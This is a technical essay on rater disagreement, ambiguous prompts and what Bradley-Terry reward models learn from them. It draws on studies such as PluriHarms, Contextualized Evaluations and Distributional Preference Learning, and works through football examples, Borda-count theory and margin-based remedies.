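It comes from a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built for *PluriHarms* to study disagreement about harm. One hundred people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They saw only the prompts, with no responses to compare. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline cases. A language model had written versions of each request at eleven levels of harm, and 64% of the final prompts come from the three middle levels. Changing the raters will flip more labels in such a set than in one full of clear cases.

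Because nobody rated the same prompt twice, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency and split the raters at the median ratio.

This measure can classify careful raters as inconsistent. The prompts in a theme were meant to differ in harm, so a rater who gives one privacy question a 10 and another an 80 may be responding to real differences between them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and they interpret this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent raters. Part of the difference may come from the themes. If almost everyone rates requests about harming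 children near 100, those ratings will be both high and uniform.

To see the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if the majority rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. Together that makes 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure probably combines both filters. The comparison also lacks a control for halving the raters at random, which would change some borderline labels too.

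The study is still a good reason to check which raters remain after filtering. It doesn't show that the discarded raters were wrong, and it cannot show that they read the prompts differently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Supplying the missing context

If raters disagree because a prompt left out some information, adding that information should make them agree more. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this.

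The study began with 3,580 queries from five sets used to test language models. About 70% came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o sorted the queries into types, and a query could have more than one type.

| Type of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |
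| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |

Only about 67 queries are labeled "ambiguous", but the label is narrow. The question about the best team is labeled incomplete, even though two raters could easily think of different leagues and prefer different answers. Prompts with several readings therefore make up between 2% and 20% of these queries, depending on how many of the incomplete ones also have several readings. GPT-4o may also have missed some second meanings, as a human sorter might.

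Malaviya and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each query needed more context. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53%. One of the models generated follow-up questions with possible answers, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three models rated important. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension. Each query had nine follow-up questions on average. In a check on 154 queries, most human reviewers found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

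The experiment had three settings:

- **No context:** the models answered the bare query, and the raters saw only the query and the two responses.
- **Context for raters:** the models again answered the bare query, but the raters also saw one set of follow-up questions and answers.
- **Context for both:** the models and the raters all saw it.

Three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three pairs of models in each of three settings, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Five language models, none of them from the pair being compared, also judged the responses. The table shows how often a judge agreed with the majority. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over the setting with no context (p < 0.05).

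| Judges and models compared | No context | Context for raters | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| People: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7%* |
| People: Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Model judges: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3%* | 74.5%* |
| Model judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6%* | 74.9%* |
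| Model judges: Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0%* | 75.9%* |

The middle column is the most relevant to what causes a disagreement, because only the raters' information changed and the models wrote their responses under the same conditions as before. In that column, agreement among people rose by between 2.7 and 5.3 points, but none of the three gains was significant. The only significant gain among people, 8.7 points, came when the models also had the context, so the responses had changed too.

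### How much agreement is that?

Random guessing scores high on this measure because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. When three raters choose at random between two options, they are unanimous a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the average score is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 67%, or 75%. If they can also declare a tie and choose all three options equally often, the average is 63%.

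According to the study's table caption, these figures exclude ties. If so, people did no better than chance without context, and about as well as chance with it. But the nine human figures all fit a count of 300 votes, which suggests that the calculation included ties as a third option. If it did, combining the figures with the published win rates shows how the votes were split. The next table adds up the three model comparisons.

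| Votes of the three people | Expected from even guessing | No context | Context for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 33 of 300 | 77 of 300 | 93 of 300 |
| Two to one | 200 of 300 | 170 of 300 | 175 of 300 |
| All different | 67 of 300 | 53 of 300 | 32 of 300 |

By this measure, people agreed more than chance would predict even without context, but only barely for Claude and Llama. There, all three people gave the same answer on 18 examples, and on 20 they split three ways, with one choosing A, one choosing B and one declaring a tie. Context mainly reduced the number of three-way splits.

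The evidence for a gain also looks stronger when the three comparisons are pooled than when they are tested separately. Average agreement rises from 69.3% to 73.4%, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors if the examples are independent. Some queries may appear in all three comparisons, so 2.4 may be slightly too high, but a small real gain still seems more likely than none.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against raw percentages for a similar reason and recommend kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Anyone repeating the experiment should report one of these along with the individual votes.

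The model judges' gains look larger, at 8 to 11 points when only the judges had the context, and all are statistically significant. But the models apparently judged all 1,881 queries, so even a small gain would be significant. A tie was the majority verdict on 6% to 8% of the examples without context and on less than 1% with it. Having fewer ties can by itself raise the agreement score, since five judges choosing at random would score about 56% with three equally likely options and 69% with two. So part of the gain may come from judges picking a winner more often, without agreeing any more about the responses.

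Malaviya and colleagues also report agreement rates of 77% to 83% for examples where one response met more of the user's stated requirements than the other. According to the caption, these rates come from human raters, but the figures in the row without context are identical to the model judges' figures. It is safer not to use the rates until someone explains the duplication.

### Why agreement might rise anyway

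Before giving an overall preference, people who saw the context went through the follow-up questions and marked whether each response satisfied the answers. People without context gave only an overall preference. A checklist makes people look for the same things in the same order, so it might raise agreement even if its contents were unrelated to the original dispute. The model judges had no checklist, so it cannot explain their gains.

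The context covers much more than the meaning of the prompt. Some follow-up questions are about meaning, such as whether the user means Apple the company or the fruit. Others are about how long or technical the answer should be, or whether the user wants a list of steps. Suppose ten people disagree about whether a short or a long answer to the necklace question is better, because their tastes differ. If the experimenter tells them that the user wants a brief reply, most will probably choose the short one. Agreement then rises, even though they had understood the question from the start.

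Context also changed the reasons people gave. GPT-4o sorted the written justifications into those about a response's surface, such as style, tone and length, and those about its content, such as relevance and correctness. With context, the share about the surface fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This fits the idea that people rely on style when they don't know what the user needs, but people who have just marked nine requirements would mention requirements more often anyway.

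The study's reversed rankings need a similar caution. Without context, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When only the raters saw the context, Gemini still led by 51% to 41%. GPT-4o moved ahead, by 53% to 33%, only after both models had seen the context and written new answers. Gemma and Jamba show the same pattern. Since giving context to human raters alone never reversed a ranking, the reversals among people may mostly reflect which model is better at following nine extra instructions. Among model judges, however, giving context to the judges alone reversed two rankings and turned a near tie between Claude and Llama into a ten-point lead for Llama.

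Even with a perfect control for the checklist, agreement under a supplied context wouldn't show that the original raters had assumed different contexts. If everyone prefers A after learning that the user means association football, naming the sport is enough to produce agreement. The raters who originally chose B may have been thinking of American football, but they may also have clicked carelessly or disliked A's tone.

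### What a decisive test would add

The most useful addition is to ask raters, before they see the responses, to write a sentence saying what they think the prompt means. Otherwise, a response that mentions 60 minutes may suggest American football to a rater who hadn't thought of it.

Asking annotators to explain their choices afterwards is unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. The explanation page secretly showed the rejected response 200 times, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed every one. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate". The page had no A or B label and no side-by-side view, so participants had to remember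 their choice to notice a swap. Some people's explanations still matched their original choice. Even so, an explanation written after a vote may partly describe whichever response is on the screen.

Raters who write down different readings may differ in other ways too. People who take "football" to mean soccer might also happen to like shorter answers. Random assignment deals with this. For a prompt with two known readings, a team could divide its raters into five groups, all judging the same two responses on the same form:

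1. Vote on the original prompt.
2. Write down a reading of the original prompt, then vote.
3. Vote on a version that names association football.
4. Vote on a version that names American football.
5. Vote on a version with an irrelevant detail, such as the user's age.

If different readings caused the split, the third group should favor A and the fourth should favor B. The fifth group should split about as the first did. If the fifth group agrees more than the first, added detail raises agreement regardless of its content. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the writing task changes the vote, for instance by making people notice that the prompt is unclear.

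The second group's answers also allow a calculation much like the one for repeated votes. As before, s is the share of raters who think of association football, and a and b are the chances that they and the other raters vote for A. Then

disagreement between any two raters − average disagreement between raters who share a reading = 2s(1 − s)(a − b)²

In the football example, s is 0.6, a is 1 and b is 0. Two raters picked at random disagree 48% of the time, but raters with the same reading never disagree, so the readings account for all 48 points. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, the overall vote is still 60% for A, but raters who share a reading disagree 36% of the time. The readings then account for only 12 of the 48 points, and clearer wording would not remove the other 36. If a and b are both 0.6, the readings account for none of the disagreement. Using values of a and b from the third and fourth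 groups would make this a causal estimate, because those raters were randomly assigned a sport to have in mind.

No published study of preference pairs appears to have asked annotators how they read the prompt before they voted, let alone combined those readings with assigned contexts and repeated votes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the rating criteria, but only for the most expensive of their three levels of checking.

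*Tracing How Annotators Think* comes closest to observing raters at work. Its interface blurred all the text except where the rater moved the mouse, and recorded the mouse's path. Three people judged each of 1,000 response pairs. They went back to the prompt in 26.1% of cases and to the response they eventually chose in 38.4%. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses, and they spent slightly longer on each word (338 milliseconds versus 315).

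These traces may help identify hesitation, but a rater in Ohio who is sure the question is about American football and a rater in Manchester who is sure it is about soccer have no reason to hesitate. They could leave identical traces and vote for opposite responses.

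## What a reward model learns when raters read a prompt differently

The football votes teach a reward model that "90 minutes" is a slightly better answer than "60 minutes". If each of the ten votes is a separate training example, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A beating B is 60%. That takes a score gap of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The gap would be the same if all ten raters knew which sport the user meant and each leaned slightly towards A. With repeated votes, a researcher could use Saravanan and colleagues' formula to tell whether the raters are split into two groups or share a slight preference. A Bradley-Terry model would still learn a gap of 0.41, because its loss depends only on the share of votes for each response.

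Many teams merge the votes into a majority label before training, which discards the four votes for B. The loss on a single label for A keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so only the other training examples, a penalty on large scores or early stopping will limit the gap. Collecting more votes per prompt makes this worse. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of prompts on which 60% of raters choose the more common reading. A majority of three raters will favor that reading on 65% of the prompts, a majority of five on 68%, and a majority of 101 on about 98%. The gap that best fits the labels grows from 0.41 with individual votes to nearly 4 with a majority of 101, although the prompts are just as ambiguous.

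Even a gap of 0.41 can have a large effect on the finished assistant. If the penalty for drifting from the starting point has weight β, ideal training multiplies the original chance of each response by e^(score/β), then rescales the chances to add up to 100%. Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to answer 90 minutes or 60. With β at 1, it ends up giving the 90-minute answer 60% of the time, in line with the votes. With β at 0.1, it gives that answer 98% of the time. Developers usually choose a β well below 1, so the assistant can end up almost always giving an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

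### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied and momentary errors of judgment. A rater's reading of an ambiguous prompt, such as which sport it refers to, is also hidden context, because the model receives only the prompt and the responses.

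They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of elections. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- There are unlimited votes, so the observed shares equal the true ones.
- Every pair of responses is compared equally often.
- The model can give any response any score.

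It also allows a small penalty on large scores. Without one, a response that won every comparison would have no finite best score.

The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. When the loss is at its minimum, raising or lowering any single score cannot reduce it further. Ignoring the penalty, this means that for every response a,

sum of predicted chances that a beats each alternative = sum of observed chances

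A response that wins more often than another in the data must also have a higher score. If its score were no higher, its predicted wins could not exceed the other's, because the predicted chance of winning rises with the score. But predicted wins have to match observed wins, and the first response has more of those. The argument still holds with the penalty, which also rises with the score.

### An answer that serves everyone comes second

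The theorem has an awkward consequence for Response C, which briefly gives both times. Suppose raters thinking of association football value A at 10, C at 8 and B at 0, while the others value B at 10, C at 8 and A at 0. C loses two points because it mentions a game the rater doesn't care about.

| | A: 90 minutes | C: both times | B: 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the six thinking of association football | 10 | 8 | 0 |
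| Value to the four thinking of American football | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Average value | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Average chance of beating the other two | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Fitted score | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |

C has the highest average value, but A gets the highest score. The six soccer raters choose A over C because A is more direct, and they outvote their four colleagues, who find A useless. With β at 0.1 and all three responses equally likely at the start, the assistant would end up giving A about 93% of the time and C about 6%.

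The fitted scores don't reproduce the votes exactly. They imply that A beats B 63% of the time and A beats C 57% of the time, but both observed rates are 60%. Matching the observed rates for A over C and C over B would require a score gap of 0.41 in each pair, which would put A 0.81 ahead of B and predict that A beats B 69% of the time. The fitted scores still satisfy the condition in the proof, since A's predicted wins (63% + 57%) equal its observed wins (60% + 60%).

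Average value isn't always the right standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can favor a minority with extreme preferences, and it requires comparing how much different people care. These concerns matter less when raters disagree about what the prompt means, because the average then describes what a single user can expect. That user either gets 8 for certain or takes a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of nothing, and most people would take the 8.

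### How far this depends on the numbers

The value of C could be anything between 0 and 10 without changing any votes. If it were 5 instead of 8, A would be the better answer on average, and the reward model would be right to rank A first. Since the votes are identical in the two cases, no method that learns only from comparisons can get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited comparisons.

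A gets the top score whenever more than half the raters think of association football, however small the majority, and B gets it whenever fewer than half do. C never comes first and can only tie when the raters are evenly split. Users may be split differently from raters. If all the raters live in the United States, as in HelpSteer2, the model will probably learn a strong preference for B, even if most of the users who later ask the question mean association football.

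The ranking also depends on which other responses are compared. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, which reads "It depends on the rules" and is worth 2 to everyone. A response's Borda count is the share of alternatives it beats under each rater's reading, averaged over the raters. A beats all three alternatives for six raters and none for the other four, so its count is 60%. C beats two of the three for everybody, so its count is 67%. The fitted scores become 0.54 for C, 0.32 for A, −0.32 for B and −0.54 for D. Adding a poor answer moves C from second place to first, although A would still beat C by six votes to four.

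That isn't a reliable fix. If C is worth 5 and D is worth 4.5, all the votes stay the same, but A now has the highest average value and wins a majority against every alternative. The model still ranks C first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can disagree with average value even when the majority agrees with it on every pair.

Real datasets also violate the assumption that every pair is compared equally often. If raters only compare A with B and A with C, then B and C get the same score, although their average values are 4 and 8. If they only compare A with B and B with C, then A and C tie. InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses cover every pair, but many datasets have only two responses per prompt. In those datasets, the score of a third response depends on what the model learned from other prompts, and the theorem is only a rough guide to it.

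Some kinds of hidden context are less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution to every response. A tired rater who misjudges each answer by a random amount fits this description fairly well. A rater's reading of the prompt does not fit it, because thinking of soccer raises A four points above its average, lowers B four points below its average and leaves C unchanged. So with enough votes, a model can learn the right order from tired raters but still get it wrong from alert raters who read the prompt differently.

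Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number, and the rest were worth either double their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so every option was still worth its number on average. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the option numbered 1 level with the one numbered 0.45, because half the time option 1 is worth nothing and loses to nearly everything.

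### Raters can change the result by voting differently

Under the Borda rule, raters can gain by misreporting a preference. Suppose the four raters thinking of American football realise that B will lose and vote for C over B, although they like B more. C's average chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, above A's 60%, so C wins. The four get an answer worth 8 to them instead of one worth nothing.

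Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as a weakness, since raters could use it to steer a model, but it also suggests a remedy for ambiguous prompts. Raters who follow the HelpSteer3 guideline, which favors responses that address an ambiguity, openly cast much the same vote. In the football example, C comes first if either camp follows that guideline, so the remedy would work even if most raters never noticed the second meaning. However, someone must have written a response like C and included it in the comparisons.

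### Training on answers to two different questions

Raters answered two different questions when they compared responses for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For half of the comparisons, they chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on the whole dataset, its input doesn't show which question the rater was answering.

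Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one model on each half and one on both. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
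|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves did worse at each task than the model trained for that task. It scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, although the raters asked about harm would presumably have rejected most of those responses. In this dataset, a developer who notices the problem can train a separate model on each half and combine the two, but with an ambiguous prompt there is usually no record of which question each rater answered.

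### Score gaps on disputed pairs

A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent two camps, but in theory it could at least learn to give similar scores to the two responses in the kinds of pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this on pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that the models had not seen in training.

They trained models based on Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, either on majority labels or on every individual vote. Some models used the Bradley-Terry formula, and others used regression to predict the 1-to-5 scores that HelpSteer2 raters give each response. The researchers also tested two large reward models released in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on HelpSteer2.

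For each pair, they measured how strongly a model favored the response it scored higher. For Bradley-Terry models, this is a probability of at least 50%. For the regression models and Nemotron, it is a difference in points, so the two scales are not comparable. A pair is an agreed preference if no rater chose against the majority, and an agreed tie if most raters called it a tie.

The last column of the table shows how well a small gap identifies strongly divided pairs, where raters on each side called their choice significantly better. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

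| Reward model | Test data | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties | AUROC for divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron, 70B | MultiPref | 7.33 points | 3.48 points | 0.400 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 0.438 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 0.482 |
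| Bradley-Terry, all votes | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 points | 0.86 points | 0.488 |
| Regression, all votes | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 points | 0.34 points | 0.481 |

All eight models had smaller gaps on agreed ties than on agreed preferences, so they had learned something about when two responses are equally good. But no model's gap identified the divided pairs. Each test set has only about 55 to 75 such pairs, so an AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.07 to 0.08 either way, and most of these results are indistinguishable from guessing. Nemotron's 0.400 is clearly worse than guessing, because its gaps tended to be larger on the divided pairs than on the others.

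Training on every vote reduced the score gaps without making them more informative. On MultiPref, the average probability for agreed preferences fell from 79% to 67%, roughly what halving the score gap would do. The figure for ties fell by about the same proportion, and the AUROC stayed below 0.5. The model therefore became less confident about everything. This is still useful because the assistant's training magnifies any gap, but rescaling the scores would also lower confidence across the board.

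Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed preferences, which is a slight overstatement for the regression model trained on majority labels. Its average gap was 1.57 points for agreed preferences and 0.86 for agreed ties. The gap was 1.22 on all diverging pairs, 22% smaller than for agreed preferences, and 1.34 on the strongly divided ones, 15% smaller. Oddly, it was larger on the pairs with the more serious disagreement, where a cautious model would have the smallest gap.

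This model's AUROC is 0.488, although one would expect it to be somewhat above 0.5 if strongly divided pairs have smaller gaps on average than agreed preferences. The most likely explanation is that the comparison group also includes agreed ties, whose gaps are smaller still. A small gap is not a reliable sign of a disputed pair, because it could mean that everyone was indifferent or that everyone cared and disagreed. Models that predict a spread of scores did better in the same tests, with AUROCs of up to 0.648.

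The reward model probably fails to generalise. A Bradley-Terry model can fit a 60% split on a pair it has trained on, but on a new pair it has to predict from the text whether raters will disagree, and the features that raters usually prefer, such as extra detail, are often the ones that divide them. Conflicting votes may also lead the model to rely on features unrelated to the dispute.

The experiment also doesn't isolate ambiguous prompts. If about a fifth of the strongly divided pairs involve an unclear prompt, as the coding of diverging pairs suggests, each test set had perhaps 10 to 15 such pairs. Nobody has published the gaps for these pairs separately. The gaps could be smaller than average if the models have learned that both answers are reasonable, or larger if they have learned to favour one reading.

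### Prompts with several correct answers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 25 preference pairs from each of six datasets and sorted the 150 prompts into those with a single correct answer and those with several. Three annotators then estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers compared the average estimate with the predictions of a popular open reward model based on DeBERTa-V3, a small language model.

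The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.802 with the estimates when a prompt had one correct answer and 0.572 when it had several. The 95% intervals are wide (roughly 0.66 to 0.89 and 0.43 to 0.69), but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model was less accurate on prompts with several correct answers, with an average error of 26 percentage points against 16. Some of the drop in correlation may still be due to the true values being closer together, which tends to lower correlations and could happen if most open-ended prompts divide people fairly evenly.

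The prompts' sources may explain some of the difference. The reward model had trained on four of the six datasets, and the prompts with several correct answers came more often from the other two. Within the four training datasets, the correlations were 0.835 and 0.691, but with so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

Prompts with several correct answers, which made up 106 of the 150, are also a much broader group than ambiguous prompts. A request for a poem has many good answers but only one reading. The annotators were predicting how other people would vote, which they can do well only if they notice why people might differ. An annotator who thinks only of soccer would predict ten votes to none for "90 minutes". This method could therefore miss the prompts on which misreading is hardest to spot.

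Padmakumar and colleagues also tested a remedy. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and used the split to set a margin:

m = |votes for the first response − 5| / 5

A unanimous result gives a margin of 1, a six-to-four split gives 0.2, and an even split gives 0. During training, the margin was subtracted from the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses before the loss was calculated. If the gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the model harder to keep widening the gap on unanimous pairs than on contested ones. The idea came from Llama 2, which set margins according to how strongly human raters said they preferred a response.

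| Test pairs | Number | Correlation, original model | Correlation, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers, all | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Several correct answers, familiar datasets | 66 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Several correct answers, new datasets | 34 | 0.251 | 0.384 |
| One correct answer, all | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| One correct answer, familiar datasets | 40 | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| One correct answer, new datasets | 10 | 0.694 | 0.766 |

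(The rows for familiar and new datasets do not add up to the totals, so at least one of the published counts is wrong.)

The gain on prompts with several correct answers is encouraging but small. The correlation rose on only three of the six datasets, fell slightly on WebGPT and InstructGPT-J, and did not change on HH-RLHF. The two models also differed in more than the margin. The original was a public download, while the researchers trained the new one themselves and chose the best of several learning rates. A model trained the same way without a margin would show how much of the gain came from the margin.

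For ambiguous prompts, the remedy depends on whether the model judge's samples differ in the same cases where people disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed. Ten samples from one language model lack the different backgrounds of ten people. If Llama assumed soccer all ten times, the football pair would get a margin of 1, and training would push the scores of A and B further apart than before. Votes from real raters would avoid that problem, although the margin could still be the same whether the raters split into two camps or all shared a slight preference.

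*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets the margin differently, using judgments about which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. The method still worked well when the researchers added noise by randomly flipping some of these judgments, more often when the two pairs were similar in strength. This is a sensible model of close calls, but it doesn't cover raters who read the prompt differently. The football raters would say that their preference between A and B was very strong, even though two of them could prefer opposite responses.

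### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the score-gap experiment on reward models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models still score the two responses in disputed pairs as far apart. The result could differ because newer models build on stronger language models, which may detect ambiguous questions more often. But developers were still training leading open reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss alone in 2025, and the Borda theorem applies to that loss however capable the underlying model is, provided the theorem's assumptions roughly hold.

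Recent research helps only indirectly. Fang and colleagues compared the score gaps of Bradley-Terry models trained on vote shares with those of models trained on majority labels, but they built both on Llama 3 models from 2024 with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings of a response often form clusters or sit at opposite extremes instead of varying slightly around an average. This makes the two-camps picture more plausible for real data, although differences in taste would also produce clusters.

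A team can test its reward model without hiring raters. It needs a few hundred ambiguous prompts, each with an answer for each reading (A and B) and one that covers both (C). The model scores all three answers for the original prompt and for two clarified versions, each naming one reading. On the football prompt, A should rank first when the prompt says "association football" and B when it says "American football". If A ranks first both times, the model has a problem that clearer prompts won't fix, such as a preference for A's wording. If the model gets both clarified versions right but still ranks A above C on the original, it can distinguish the readings and has learned to favor the more common one. With 400 prompts, the team could estimate the share showing this pattern to within about five percentage points.

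## Detecting and labelling ambiguous prompts

Developers who want to treat ambiguous prompts differently can get labels from raters, from a language model that reads the prompt, or from a reward model that predicts disagreement. Asking raters to write down what they took a prompt to mean gives the most direct evidence but costs the most per prompt. Predicting disagreement takes little compute once a model is trained, but the published predictors are only modestly better than chance, and most of the disagreements they flag are not about the prompt's meaning.

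| Source of the label | Main cost | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flag unclear prompts | One more box on the form | Prompts that look unclear | Second meanings that nobody notices |
| Raters state their reading | A sentence from each rater, plus grouping the answers | Prompts that raters read differently | Readings that none of these raters had |
| Language model | One or more calls per prompt | Readings that someone might have | Which readings the raters used |
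| Reward model that predicts disagreement | Several votes on thousands of pairs for training, then very little | Pairs likely to split raters | Why they split |

### What raters do with unclear prompts

Raters for InstructGPT marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The share was 5.1% among the prompts used to collect example answers, and the contractors had written most of those prompts themselves. Some prompts lacked this label because the labelling form changed during the project.

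The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations cover the football prompt. Raters were to favor responses that are sensitive to an international audience, so "football" shouldn't mean American football. If an instruction was too confusing, a helpful response would ask for clarification. Under these instructions, all ten football raters would presumably choose A over B. The prompt would still be ambiguous, but the disagreement that might have revealed this would be gone.

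*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons for raters to skip a task, but an unclear prompt is not one of them: personal information, a foreign language, a need for coding skills, and questions about the assistant itself. The researchers clarified with their vendor how to judge helpfulness when instructions are unclear, but the published guidelines don't include the rule. Agreement on helpfulness then rose from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.706. Other changes contributed, including keeping only the three closest ratings, so the effect of the rule is unknown.

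The HelpSteer3 guidelines from Wang and colleagues add a box for raters to tick when a response should have addressed a false premise, mistake or ambiguity in the prompt. Raters must not tick it if the response follows a natural interpretation that is easy to understand. The answers "90 minutes" and "60 minutes" both follow such an interpretation, so raters should leave the box blank for both. The box marks responses that handle an unclear prompt badly, and it doesn't separate ambiguity from false premises. In both HelpSteer datasets, raters may treat a clarifying question as the best response.

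According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each vote in MultiPref includes separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. These preferences would not explain the football split, since each group would consider the other's answer untruthful. Ties make up 26% of the votes, but a tie doesn't show whether the rater noticed two meanings or found the responses equally good.

Raters' written justifications may show how they interpreted an ambiguous prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort justifications by the qualities they mentioned. About 90% mentioned something close to the dataset's rating criteria, while 6% mentioned other matters of style. A team could use a similar method to sort existing justifications by the meaning the rater assumed. For example, "An American football game lasts 60 minutes" would show that the rater took "football" to mean American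 football, but sorting by qualities would classify it only as a comment on correctness.

For new data, asking raters which meaning they assumed should detect ambiguity better than asking them to flag ambiguous prompts. Suppose each rater has a one-in-ten chance of noticing that "football" has two meanings. At least one of three raters will then flag the prompt 27% of the time. If raters are instead asked which sport they assumed, and 60% assume one and 40% the other, three raters' answers will differ 72% of the time, even if nobody notices the ambiguity. At $0.50 per answer, the price per label in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, three answers for each of 10,000 prompts would cost $15,000. A smaller random sample would be enough to estimate how common ambiguous prompts are.

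### Asking a language model

A language model can label every prompt before anyone rates a response. It could also flag the football prompt as ambiguous even if all the raters in a dataset live in the United States and agree that the answer is 60 minutes.

The wording of the screening question strongly affects which prompts are flagged. Asking whether a query needs more context flags underspecified prompts in the broad sense, because almost any request for advice would benefit from more context. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, three models agreed that 53% of 3,580 queries needed more context, but only 2% to 20% of the queries had several readings. Even if the screening caught every query with several readings, these would make up at most 38% of the flagged queries.

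A narrower test would have the model list the reasonable readings and write a short answer for each. The prompt is flagged only if a good answer to one reading would be a bad answer to another. This fits the definition of an ambiguous prompt much more closely, but it doesn't show how many people hold each reading. A model might list a meaning of "football" that no user intends. Comparing the model's readings with raters' readings on a few hundred prompts would show how often the model is right, and a team should repeat that check when it changes models.

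### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one number. The spread is meant to represent how different people would judge the response. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a version that describes the scores with a normal curve, which has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance). If the scores of two responses vary independently, then

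P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

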